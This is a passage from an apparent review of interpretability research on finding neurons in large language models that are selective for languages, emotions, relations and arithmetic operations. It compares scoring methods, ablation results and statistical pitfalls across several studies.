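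The most important information LAPE discards is probably the strength of the activation. The example neuron has a positive activation on all three capital prompts and on two of the three prompts for each of the other operations. Its entropy is 1.08, almost the maximum, so LAPE would class it as unselective even though the operation explains 84% of its variance.

Whether this matters in practice seems to depend on the task. Tang and colleagues found that setting LAPE's neurons for a language to zero mainly harmed that language, while entropy calculated from mean activations gave less specific neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, got a very different result for emotions. They compared four scores, all calculated from the same activation frequencies, and took the top 0.5% of neurons for each:

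- how often the neuron is active for the emotion
- its entropy across emotions (LAPE)
- how far its frequency for the emotion is from its average frequency
- the margin between its most frequent emotion and the runner-up

The table gives the change in accuracy on the target emotion after the selected neurons were set to zero, minus the average change on the other emotions, in percentage points. A large negative value means that the damage was specific to the target.

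| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Entropy (LAPE) | 1.0 | 0.1 | −4.6 |
| Distance from average | −13.3 | −12.4 | −13.2 |
| Margin over runner-up | −15.3 | −12.1 | −15.3 |

The formula alone therefore determined whether the experiment seemed to find emotion neurons. Ranking neurons by frequency was useless because the most frequently active ones tend to be active for everything. In Audio Flamingo 3, removing them reduced accuracy by about 35 points on both the target emotion and the others. LAPE may do better on languages because two languages differ in almost every word, which changes how often many neurons are active. Prompts about capitals and currencies share most of their words, so a search for operation neurons may be more like the search for emotion neurons.

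### Neurons that signal by low activation

Like any count of positive activations, LAPE and plain frequency miss whatever a neuron signals below zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a successor to LAPE that compares the whole range of activations. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions of the neuron's activation overlap:

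overlap = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then splits the languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible, and selects the neuron if even the closest pair across the groups overlaps very little. It treats the neuron as specific to the smaller group. This works whether the neuron's activation on English is unusually high or unusually low.

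Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average activation on English text. LAPE can't detect these neurons, but they affect the output. Changing them switched a model from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the English neurons with positive averages and 1% for LAPE's neurons. For switching from another language into English, the neurons with positive averages and LAPE's neurons worked better. Low activation therefore seems to have a function of its own in these models, at least for English.

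These studies record only the neuron's gate, σ(w_gate · x), not its full activation, a_i. This choice favours LAPE because the gate is positive about a quarter of the time, and that fraction varies between languages. The full activation is positive about half the time in every language, so how often it is positive does little to distinguish one language from another.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared selecting neurons by the gate with selecting them by the full activation in Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, it divided the damage to the target language by the damage to other languages. Using the full activation instead of the gate reduced this ratio from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE, but only from 274 to 194 for the overlap method. The exact ratios are unstable because the damage to other languages is close to zero, but the difference between the methods is large.

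### Good probes and good rankings

Around 2020, researchers usually ranked units with a probe, a small classifier that they trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe gives each unit a weight, and they ranked the units by the absolute size of their weights. The probe minimised

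−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where θ is the list of weights. The λ₁ term pushes most weights to zero and favours a few focused units, while the λ₂ term spreads the weight over units that carry similar information. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the researcher balances the two. Durrani and colleagues studied the outputs of whole layers, so these are units rather than MLP neurons.

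To check the ranking, they kept only 20% of the units and measured the probe's accuracy. For parts of speech in BERT, a model that predicts missing words, the probe was right 90% of the time with the top units, 28% with random ones and 17% with the bottom ones. For a harder task about sentence structure, the figures were 75%, 71% and 59%, so the top units were hardly better than random ones. They had also chosen λ₁ and λ₂ partly to make the top units do better than the bottom ones, which makes the ranking look somewhat better than it is.

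Durrani and colleagues use "selectivity" in a different sense, to mean the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels for each word. This difference measures whether the probe has learned the property or merely memorised words, not how one neuron responds to two factors.

Antverg and Belinkov showed that a good probe does not guarantee a good neuron ranking. They paired two probes with rankings from both probes, rankings from their own probe-free score, and random and reversed rankings, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe was with its own best ranking. High accuracy may therefore reflect a powerful probe rather than well-chosen neurons.

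A ranking can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top units towards their average for a different label, such as the past tense, and checked whether the model changed "makes" to "made" rather than switching to another verb. Their probe-free ranking was usually worse than the others at choosing units for a probe, but it usually did best on this test, and with fewer units. For English tense in an early layer, it produced the right kind of change in 38% of predictions with 30 units, compared with 26% with 150 units for the ranking from the more powerful probe.

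### Scoring a neuron's effect on the answer

Attribution scores measure influence directly, using the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. Let F be a measure of the model's answer, such as the log probability of "Paris". The simplest score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient:

A_i = a_i × ∂F/∂a_i

If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is 0.3, its score is their product, 0.6, which estimates how much F would fall if we set the neuron to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every neuron, whereas ablating each neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

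The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Suppose F rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although removing the neuron would lower F by 1. Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. In this example the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the correct score of 1.

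In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) use integrated gradients in a method called NeuronLLM. They gave models multiple-choice questions and set F to the probability of the correct option compared with the three wrong ones. They compared the options because a neuron may raise the probability of all four, which doesn't help the model choose. They asked each question three times with the options in a different order and added the scores, so that a lucky guess would count for less.

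A neuron with a large positive score supports the correct answer, and one with a large negative score inhibits it. Most earlier methods kept only the supporting neurons. In LLaMA 2-7B, silencing supporting neurons and doubling the activations of inhibiting ones, 100 neurons in all (0.03% of the total), reduced accuracy by 51% of its original value, averaged over four tasks. The reduction was 42% with only supporting neurons and 45% with only inhibiting ones. The 51% figure is somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of the two types and reported the best.

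Choosing the 100 neurons with the highest activations had almost no effect. Ranking by highest activation would also miss the English neurons that signal by low activation, and it doesn't distinguish supporting neurons from inhibiting ones.

However, attribution measures importance, and a neuron can be important for every operation and every entity. For example, a neuron that helps the model produce any short answer would score highly across the whole grid without tracking a particular operation or entity. To look for selectivity, researchers can calculate the attribution score in every cell and divide the variance across cells between operation and entity, as they would with activations.

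### From a ranking to a set of neurons

Other decisions can affect the result as much as the scoring formula, including whether to keep the signs of the activations. If a neuron's activation is +3 on capital prompts and −3 on all others, the signed values separate the two groups perfectly, but the absolute values are all equal. If the neuron instead alternates between +3 and −3 on capital prompts and stays at 0 elsewhere, the signed means are equal, but the means of the absolute values differ. It is safest to calculate both versions. Researchers should also rank neurons by the absolute size of the final score, so that they don't miss those with a strong negative preference, and record the score's sign.

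The score also depends on which tokens are counted. Harada and Hamada read activations at the last token, while Tang and colleagues counted over every token in long texts. In a ten-token prompt, a neuron that responds only at the last token is active on 10% of tokens. Counted over every token, it would fall below a minimum frequency of 51.5% and be excluded, even if it responded to every capital prompt and nothing else.

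Researchers then have to decide how many neurons to keep. Taking the k highest-scoring neurons is simple and makes methods easy to compare, but it always returns k neurons, even if every score is noise. The choice of k also varies widely. Li and colleagues took 100 neurons. Harada and Hamada took the top 1,000 for each trait to see which layers they were in, the top 10% to measure the overlap between traits, and the top 30% to change the model's behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, 30% is about 138,000 neurons, so many that it is hard to say the trait has been localised.

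The top of a ranking can also be unstable even when the ranking as a whole is stable. Zhao and colleagues' multilingual study ranked emotion neurons separately for each language. In one model, the rankings for some language pairs correlated at about 0.6, but across all four models, the top 0.5% of neurons for two languages usually had a Jaccard similarity below 0.10. A list of selected neurons therefore needs to come with the scores, so readers can see whether the neurons just below the cutoff scored almost as high.

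A threshold based on statistical significance has the advantage that it can return no neurons at all, but it must account for the number of neurons tested. In the nine-cell example, the standard test treats the remainder as noise and compares the operation effect with it, after dividing each by its number of independent values. This gives F = (32/2) / (4/4) = 16 and p = 0.012, which would be good evidence for a neuron chosen in advance. But in a search of Llama-3-8B, about 5,700 neurons would score at least this high by chance.

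The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A 5% level becomes 0.05 / 458,752, or about 1 in 9 million. On a nine-cell grid, a neuron would need an F of about 6,000 to pass, so the researcher needs many more prompts. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons below a chosen level, such as 5%, rather than to avoid even one. Neither correction helps with confounds such as the type of answer.

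Finally, the score that gets a neuron selected tends to overestimate its selectivity. If none of the neurons in Llama-3-8B had any preference, the highest of their 458,752 scores would probably still be about 4.7 standard errors above zero by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting neurons on one half of the prompts and reporting their scores on the other half, where a neuron selected by chance would score about zero on average. The two halves should use different entities and different templates.

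## Are there neurons for a relation, whatever the entity?

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* is the most direct search for neurons that respond to a relation such as "CEO of", whichever company the prompt names. It examined the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. There is fairly good evidence that the neurons it found matter for their relations. The evidence that they respond regardless of the entity is weaker, and much weaker for some relations than for others.

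### Selecting the units

The study used the 12 relations that had more than 300 facts each in a dataset of 25 relations. Six are about people (father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and playing position), two about companies (CEO and headquarters) and two about landmarks (country and continent). The other two are the company that makes a product and the constellation that contains a star.

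For each relation, the study set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". It discarded every prompt for which the model's first two tokens didn't match the correct answer, because relation neurons should be active when the model succeeds. It averaged each unit's output over all the tokens in a prompt, then ranked the units by their average precision in distinguishing the remaining prompts from four times as many about other relations, and kept the top 3,000. Drawing different comparison prompts hardly changed the selection.

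These are "units" rather than neurons because the study counted three kinds of output. Each neuron has two of them, the products w_gate · x and w_up · x, so it enters the ranking twice. The third kind is a coordinate of the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream, and each coordinate combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Llama-2-7B therefore has 835,584 units but only 352,256 neurons, and 3,000 units are about 0.4% of all units.

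The kind of unit makes a large difference. When the study chose all 3,000 units from the up products, deactivating them had little effect on most relations. When it chose them all from the gate products, deactivating them did nearly as much damage as deactivating the mixed selection. Setting either product to zero silences the neuron completely, so the gate ranking must have picked more important neurons. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the choice of signal affects the results. It is a follow-up rather than an independent check, since three of its four authors worked on the original study.

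Most of the selected units were in the middle layers, whereas neurons for particular languages tend to be in the first and last few. The study's explanation is that the model has to process the words and syntax of a prompt before it can identify the relation.

### Deactivating them

The main test was to set a relation's 3,000 units to zero and ask the model the 50 questions set aside for that relation. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference on average over ten draws. However, accuracy fell to zero only when the 13B model was asked which country a landmark is in.

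Accuracy fell as the study deactivated more units, but at very different rates for different relations. In the 7B model, deactivating 50 units reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments fell by a similar amount. For occupations, the model still got about 20% right with 50,000 units deactivated, or 6% of the total. The study suggests that a relation with few possible answers depends on fewer units. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in attention heads, where the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

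A fixed cutoff of 3,000 therefore means different things for different relations. Hirlimann and colleagues likewise found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* tested why more answers fail as more units are deactivated. The test used the 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly without the top 1,000 units but incorrectly without the top 3,000. When only the extra 2,000 units were deactivated, 25 of the 103 answers failed, so the other 78 failed only when both groups were off. This suggests that the groups can partly stand in for each other. The pattern was weaker for questions about mothers and playing positions, where 16 of 27 answers failed with only the extra units off. The paper's final version accordingly claims that many neurons contribute jointly to a fact and that none fully encodes it alone.

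The smaller deactivations were fairly specific to the target relation, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the pattern. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed roughly stable until the study had deactivated somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 units. The effect was least specific when the study deactivated the top 50,000 units for company headquarters, which reduced accuracy on every relation almost to zero.

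Common facts may be more robust than rare ones. The study compared facts that survived the loss of 3,000 units with facts that didn't, by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. It used Dolma, a public text collection, because Llama 2's training data is not available. The surviving facts appeared in more documents on average for all but three relations in the 7B model and all but two in the 13B model. The difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model (p = 0.03, versus 0.11 for 7B).

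### Shared units and interference

In the 7B model, the 3,000-unit sets for a person's occupation and playing position shared 297 units, and those for mother and father shared 2,053, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 11. In both models, deactivating the units for a person's sport also greatly reduced accuracy on playing positions, but the reverse was not true. The study suggests that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. Some other effects are harder to explain. For example, deactivating the constellation units in either model also reduced accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is on.

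The study then translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and deactivated the units it had found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly every language. This suggests that the units don't respond only to English wording, because a unit that responded only to the English word "mother" would have no obvious role in a French question. It is weaker evidence that the units don't respond to particular entities, since most names are the same in English and French. The transfer was also incomplete, as deactivating the 13B model's units for a landmark's country eliminated the correct answers in English but not in German.

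Deactivating the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another, an effect the study calls interference. In the 7B model, deactivating the neurons for any one of 5 of the 11 other relations raised accuracy on questions about who someone's mother is. Deactivating the neurons for a landmark's country helped the 7B model name its continent but made the 13B model worse at it.

The study attributes the improvements to units that interfere with the model's handling of other relations. Chance could also explain some of the smaller improvements, because each relation had only 50 questions and the study reports changes relative to the original accuracy. If a model had originally answered 10 questions correctly, two more correct answers would count as a 20% improvement.

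### The relation or the type of entity?

The study argues that entities can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the test questions used new entities. This doesn't rule out units that respond to a type of entity, such as companies (see the section on prompts).

How serious this is depends on the comparison prompts. Suppose a unit is equally active on every prompt about a company and inactive on everything else. In the search for "CEO of" units, the only comparison prompts that activate it are those about headquarters. If the comparison prompts came evenly from the other 11 relations, there would be 4/11 of a headquarters prompt for every CEO prompt, and the unit's average precision would be about

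1 / (1 + 4/11) ≈ 0.73

A unit that responded at random would score about 0.2. The same calculation for the other types gives very different results.

| Type of subject | Relations in the study | Average precision of a unit that tracks only the type |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 0.35 |
| Company | 2 | 0.73 |
| Landmark | 2 | 0.73 |
| Product | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 1 |

For products and stars, the selection can't distinguish units for the relation from units for the type of entity. Constellations were among the relations most sensitive to deactivation, but this problem makes that result one of the hardest in the study to interpret. The problem seems less severe for relations about people, though it can still arise. Only some people play an instrument professionally, so a "musician" unit could score close to 1 in the search for instrument units.

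Comparing relations for the same type of entity gives better evidence. If the CEO units were mainly company units, removing them should also make the model worse at naming headquarters. Instead, accuracy on headquarters rose slightly in both models, even though the CEO and headquarters units overlapped extensively. This is probably the study's best evidence that the damage is specific to a relation, but it's not conclusive, because the model may have had other units that could supply the same information about companies. For products and stars, the study had no second relation to compare.

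Mother and father come closest to a crossed design, because many of the same people appear under both relations. The study suggests that this is why the two sets share so many units, but the relations are also very similar, which could explain the overlap instead. If the shared people are the reason, the choice of entities does affect which units the method selects, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that entities are not a confound. Hirlimann and colleagues conclude that the overlap between relations is structural and doesn't come from shared subjects, but two relations with no subjects in common can still have subjects of the same type, as "CEO of" and "headquarters of" do.

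In the follow-up, Hirlimann and colleagues found no strong set of units for the company that makes a product, which they attribute to the variety of products in the category. Restricting the category to cars gave a much stronger ablation result. That may well be because "which company makes this car" is closer to how the model organises its knowledge. But the restriction also makes the subjects more alike, so here too, units that track cars could contribute to the stronger result.

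### Looking for the types directly

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* used the same method to select 3,000 units for each of 11 entity types, such as company, landmark, person and star. The prompts were short fragments such as "Lincoln has a", where a sensible continuation depends on the name. The paper then counted how many units each entity type shared with each relation.

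In the 13B model, most units belonged to a relation or a concept, but not both. The exceptions mostly involved a relation and the type of its subject or answer. Units for "CEO of" overlapped with those for "company", and units for a landmark's continent overlapped with those for "landmark", which are both subject types. Units for a company's headquarters overlapped with those for "city", the answer type. A unit that seems to track a relation may therefore be tracking the type of the subject or answer instead.

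The neurons for "person" overlapped little with those for relations such as "mother of". The study suggests that "person" may be too general a concept. Another possible explanation is that many of the comparison prompts for "mother of" were also about people, which would have pushed "person" neurons down the ranking. This can't fully explain the result, though, because in the 7B model the "person" neurons overlapped somewhat with those for all the relations about people.

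The study concludes that models represent relations and concepts largely separately, but the overlap counts probably exaggerate the separation. A unit that ranks 2,900th for "CEO of" and 3,100th for "company" counts only as a relation unit, although it detects both almost equally well. The two searches also used very different prompts, so a unit that tracks companies in complete questions but not in fragments like "Lincoln has a" would appear unrelated to companies.

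In tests with 100 questions per concept, deactivating the concept units sharply reduced accuracy for stars, superheroes and Pokémon, but in the 13B model accuracy stayed about the same for people and rose for presidents. The units that were important for questions about stars had been selected without any question about constellations, so if deactivating a unit makes constellation answers worse, that doesn't show that the unit tracks the constellation relation.

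All of these concepts are types, so the check can't show whether the relation units overlap with units for a particular company or person. Testing for that overlap would show more directly whether the model separates operations from entities.

### What a crossed set would add

Suppose researchers asked for the CEO, headquarters, industry and founding year of each of 100 companies. A unit that tracked companies in general would be equally active on all four questions, so its average precision for "CEO of" would be about 0.25, no better than chance. The same unit could score 0.73 in the original design. A unit that tracked the "CEO of" relation would still score close to 1.

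The same recordings would also show which units distinguish one company from another, so researchers could measure the overlap between relation units and entity units without changing the prompts. The deactivation test would also be more informative, because deactivating the CEO units should harm answers about the CEOs of new companies but leave the other three answers about those companies intact.

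*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates why it matters to repeat subjects across relations. It describes a separate network trained to predict a fact's object from representations of its subject and relation. In the arithmetic facts, the same number appears under several relations, as in 13 + 6 = 19 and 13 − 3 = 10, so the number alone doesn't determine the answer. When random vectors replaced the relation representations, the network could still memorise its training facts perfectly but did far worse on held-out pairs. If each number had appeared under only one relation, the network could have succeeded without using the relation. Likewise, a language model asked for the CEOs of one set of companies and the headquarters of another could answer from the company alone.

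### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and there seems to be no independent replication of the deactivation results in a newer model, so it isn't safe to assume that they carry over. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked groups of layers in several model families and measured how much this impaired the recall of facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the early MLP layers impaired recall the most, but in Llama-3.2-3B and most Qwen models, the early attention layers were more important. A search limited to MLP blocks could miss much of the mechanism in those models. However, these results concern the recall of whole facts, and the units that identify a relation may be somewhere else.

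Components larger than neurons may also specialise in relations or entities. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of OLMo-7B through training and sorted them into four roles: general, specific to an entity, specific to the answers of a relation, and specific to the answer of a single fact. They classified each feed-forward block as a whole, so a block with an entity role could still contain neurons that track relations.

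## Are there neurons for an arithmetic operation, whatever the numbers?

Arithmetic is a cleaner test than factual recall, because researchers can apply the same few operators to the same numbers and nearly every combination has an answer. The neurons they have found so far mostly respond to particular numbers or results. None of the main studies found a neuron that responds to addition whatever the numbers, but most of their methods would have missed one.

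The grid of operators and operands also has gaps. Researchers usually keep only the problems whose answer is a single token, which in Llama-3 means a whole number up to about 1,000. Most products are larger than that, so Naganna and colleagues had only 2,520 usable multiplication problems, compared with at least 20,000 for each of the other operators. The remaining multiplications have smaller operands, so a neuron that responds to small numbers could be mistaken for one that responds to multiplication.

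### Early evidence from GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for arithmetic units in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In layer 19, they scored each of the MLP block's 4,096 output coordinates, which are units rather than neurons.

To score a unit, they took two questions with the same operator but different operands, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "How much is 5 plus 9?". They copied the unit's value from the first question into the second and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the first question's result. They did the same for arithmetic in number words, for factual questions, and for questions that only require finding a number in the prompt ("Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?"). For each task, they kept the 400 units with the largest effects.

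Two random sets of 400 units would share 9.8% of their units. The sets for arithmetic with numerals and with number words shared 50%, so many of the same units matter in both formats. The arithmetic sets shared only 22–23% of their units with the set for finding a number, although the answer to both tasks is a number, and 9–10% with the set for factual recall, which is no more than chance.

The units are therefore fairly specific to arithmetic, but they may not track an operation. Both questions in each pair had the same operator, so a unit that depended only on the operator would have had the same value in both, and copying it would have changed nothing. The method could only find units that vary with the operands.

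Another experiment by Stolfo and colleagues suggests that the later MLP blocks at the last token mainly carry the result. When they copied the outputs of whole MLP blocks from one question to another, these later blocks accounted for 40% of the combined effect of all the blocks. The share fell to 4% when the two questions had different operands but the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

### A bag of heuristics

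Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one neuron's activation at the equals sign with its activation on another problem. For each operator, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effect in each of the last 16 layers, a total of 3,200, or about 1.4% of the neurons in those layers. When they held the other neurons in those layers at their average activations, the correct answers still scored almost as high as before.

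They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =", it contributes to the answer as follows:

1. Attention heads copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last token.
2. The result, 158, is between 150 and 180, so the neuron is highly active at that token.
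3. The neuron adds a large multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.
4. This raises the scores of the tokens for numbers from 150 to 180, including "158".

Other neurons have to pick out 158 from the rest of the numbers in this range. For example, a neuron for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for results with a 5 in the tens place would then leave only 158. Each neuron raises the score of the correct answer slightly, and together they put it ahead of the others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

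Some neurons respond to the operands instead. One neuron in layer 16 is active on additions with small operands. Another, in layer 30, is active when a subtraction has two equal operands, and it raises the score of the answer 0.

Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons automatically. One label was for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, of which there are about 4,200 when the operands range from 0 to 300. A neuron received this label if at least 60% of the 4,200 problems on which it contributed most to the correct answer had a result in that range. About 91% of the selected neurons received at least one label.

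The labels also predict which problems a neuron matters for. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because neurons for other heuristics also supported the correct answer.

None of the labels could describe an operator neuron, though. Nikankin and colleagues plotted and labelled the neurons separately for each operator, and every label refers to operands or results. A neuron that was equally active on all subtractions would have a flat plot, which fits none of the labels. Some of the 9% of neurons without a label could be operator neurons, although the ones the researchers inspected had hard-to-identify patterns.

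The sets for different operators overlap considerably. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for an average pair of operators, the neurons in both sets make up 54% of all the neurons in the two sets combined. Two sets of 3,200 would then share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each, so at most about 30% of an operator's neurons could be unique to it. That is lower than the 45% or so that they describe as unique. Most of these neurons therefore matter for more than one operator, which would make sense if they track the result.

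### From symbols to words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether such neurons depend on how a problem is written. For each operator, they ranked neurons separately on symbols, Python code and word problems. They used a gradient-based estimate to choose 2,000 candidates per layer and measured each one's effect by replacing its activation. They then looked for neurons near the top of all three rankings.

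They found 784 such neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B. The three rankings agreed most on the top 50–100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

Most of the later MLP blocks' contribution to arithmetic comes from the shared neurons. When Naganna and colleagues held all the other neurons in those blocks at their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct answer. Multiplication and division required more neurons than addition and subtraction. Holding only the shared neurons at their averages seriously impaired the model's arithmetic, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The attention modules and earlier layers worked normally throughout, so these results don't show that the shared neurons can do arithmetic on their own.

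Copying the shared neurons' activations between formats repaired nearly all the failures in addition and subtraction, but was less effective for the other operators. It repaired 80–85% of failures in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code.

The neurons' responses were less stable across the three formats than their importance. Naganna and colleagues labelled the neurons with the method from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that 54% of the addition neurons had the same kinds of label in all three formats, compared with only 20–25% for the other operators. Both figures are higher than the 1–5% expected by chance. Many of the remaining neurons kept some of their labels, but their responses still changed with the format, so Naganna and colleagues' term "form-invariant"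 is too strong for them.

For addition problems in symbols, about 79% of the labels describe the result, such as its range, digits or remainder after division, which suggests that many of the neurons track results. The other labels describe the operands. A problem has the same result in symbols, words and code, so a neuron that tracks results would pass this test as easily as one that tracks addition. Distinguishing the two requires comparing operators, but the study analyses each operator separately.

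### The same 28 neurons for sums, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues varied what Llama-3.1-8B had to add. They gave it every combination of start and offset for weekdays, months and hours, along with sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and then looked for the neurons that combine the two inputs.

They first found where the model represents each input and the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping only those directions between prompts has the effect of swapping one variable. For example, if a set of directions represents the starting month, copying their values from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October.

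In the calendar and clock tasks, Feucht and colleagues could swap either the start or the offset with more than 95% accuracy just before the MLP block of layer 18. Just after the block, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this block.

The second step was to find the neurons in this block that write to the answer directions. For a neuron with output vector v_i, Feucht and colleagues calculated

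ω_i = ‖R v_i‖ / ‖v_i‖

where R v_i is the part of the vector that lies along the answer directions. The score is 1 if the whole vector lies along them and 0 if none of it does. With 16 answer directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would score about 0.06.

For sums, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28. The counts for months and weekdays may be lower partly because they used only 8 answer directions, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

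Feucht and colleagues tested these 28 neurons by setting either their activations or those of all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. They also reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. For weekdays, months and hours, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | The 28 reversed | Chance |
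|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 | 4 |

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums by about 70 points, while setting the other 14,308 to zero lowered it by only 8. Most of the additional errors in the second case came from sums with two large operands, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that handle larger numbers. The 86% accuracy also depends on all the other layers, which worked normally.

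The set is less complete for some other wordings. When a question about hours mentioned a flight, the intact model was right only 39% of the time. With only the 28 neurons active in layer 18, accuracy was 20%, slightly below the 23% it reached with those neurons set to zero, so other neurons in the layer must matter for that prompt.

### How the 28 neurons add

The copying experiment in the section on prompts showed that the model adds months as ordinary numbers and only later turns the sum into a month. In the reverse experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from sums such as "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, weekdays or hours. The model then gave the matching answer (February, for a question about months) at least 40% of the time.

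The model represents the sum as positions on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 are at the same position, 72 degrees from the start. On a circle with a period of 20, 12 is at 216 degrees, while 2 and 22 are at 36 degrees. It takes several circles together to identify the number. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each of the 28 neurons writes mainly to one of them.

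Neuron 8887 belongs to the group with a period of 5. On questions about hours, each of its two factors responds to a different input. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and its other factor is active when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5, such as six hours. The neuron's activation is therefore high for six hours after 15:00. Five hours after 16:00 gives the same sum, 21, but neither factor is active.

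The neuron therefore responds to combinations of start and offset, not to 15:00, the offset or the sum alone. If we group starts and offsets by their remainders after division by 5, we get a grid of 25 cells, and an idealised version of this neuron is active in only one. In an analysis of variance, start and offset would each account for 17% of the variation in its activity, and their interaction for 67%. Other neurons with the same period respond to other combinations, and their outputs add up to the correct position on the circle.

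On questions about hours, Feucht and colleagues classify 17 of the 28 neurons as splitting the inputs in this way. In the other 11, both factors respond to both inputs. On ordinary sums, all 28 neurons mix the inputs, possibly because the model has already started combining the two numbers before layer 18.

Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Neuron 10297 responds when one input is odd and the other even, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Their output vectors point almost the same way when projected onto the answer directions, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons push the answer in opposite directions. Setting just these two to zero shifted probability from the correct month to neighbouring months.

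The same neuron often responds to the same numbers across tasks. For instance, neuron 8409 responds similarly to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00. This is good evidence that the neurons don't depend on whether the entity is a month, an hour or a plain number. But all four tasks require addition, so the same neurons might be just as important for subtraction. The results also come from one model, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

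### Adding digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models use different neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They tested three-digit additions and subtractions, mainly in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B. To find the neurons for units, they grouped problems by their last digits, so 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 were in the same group because both require 7 + 1. They then calculated each neuron's Fisher score, which also compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

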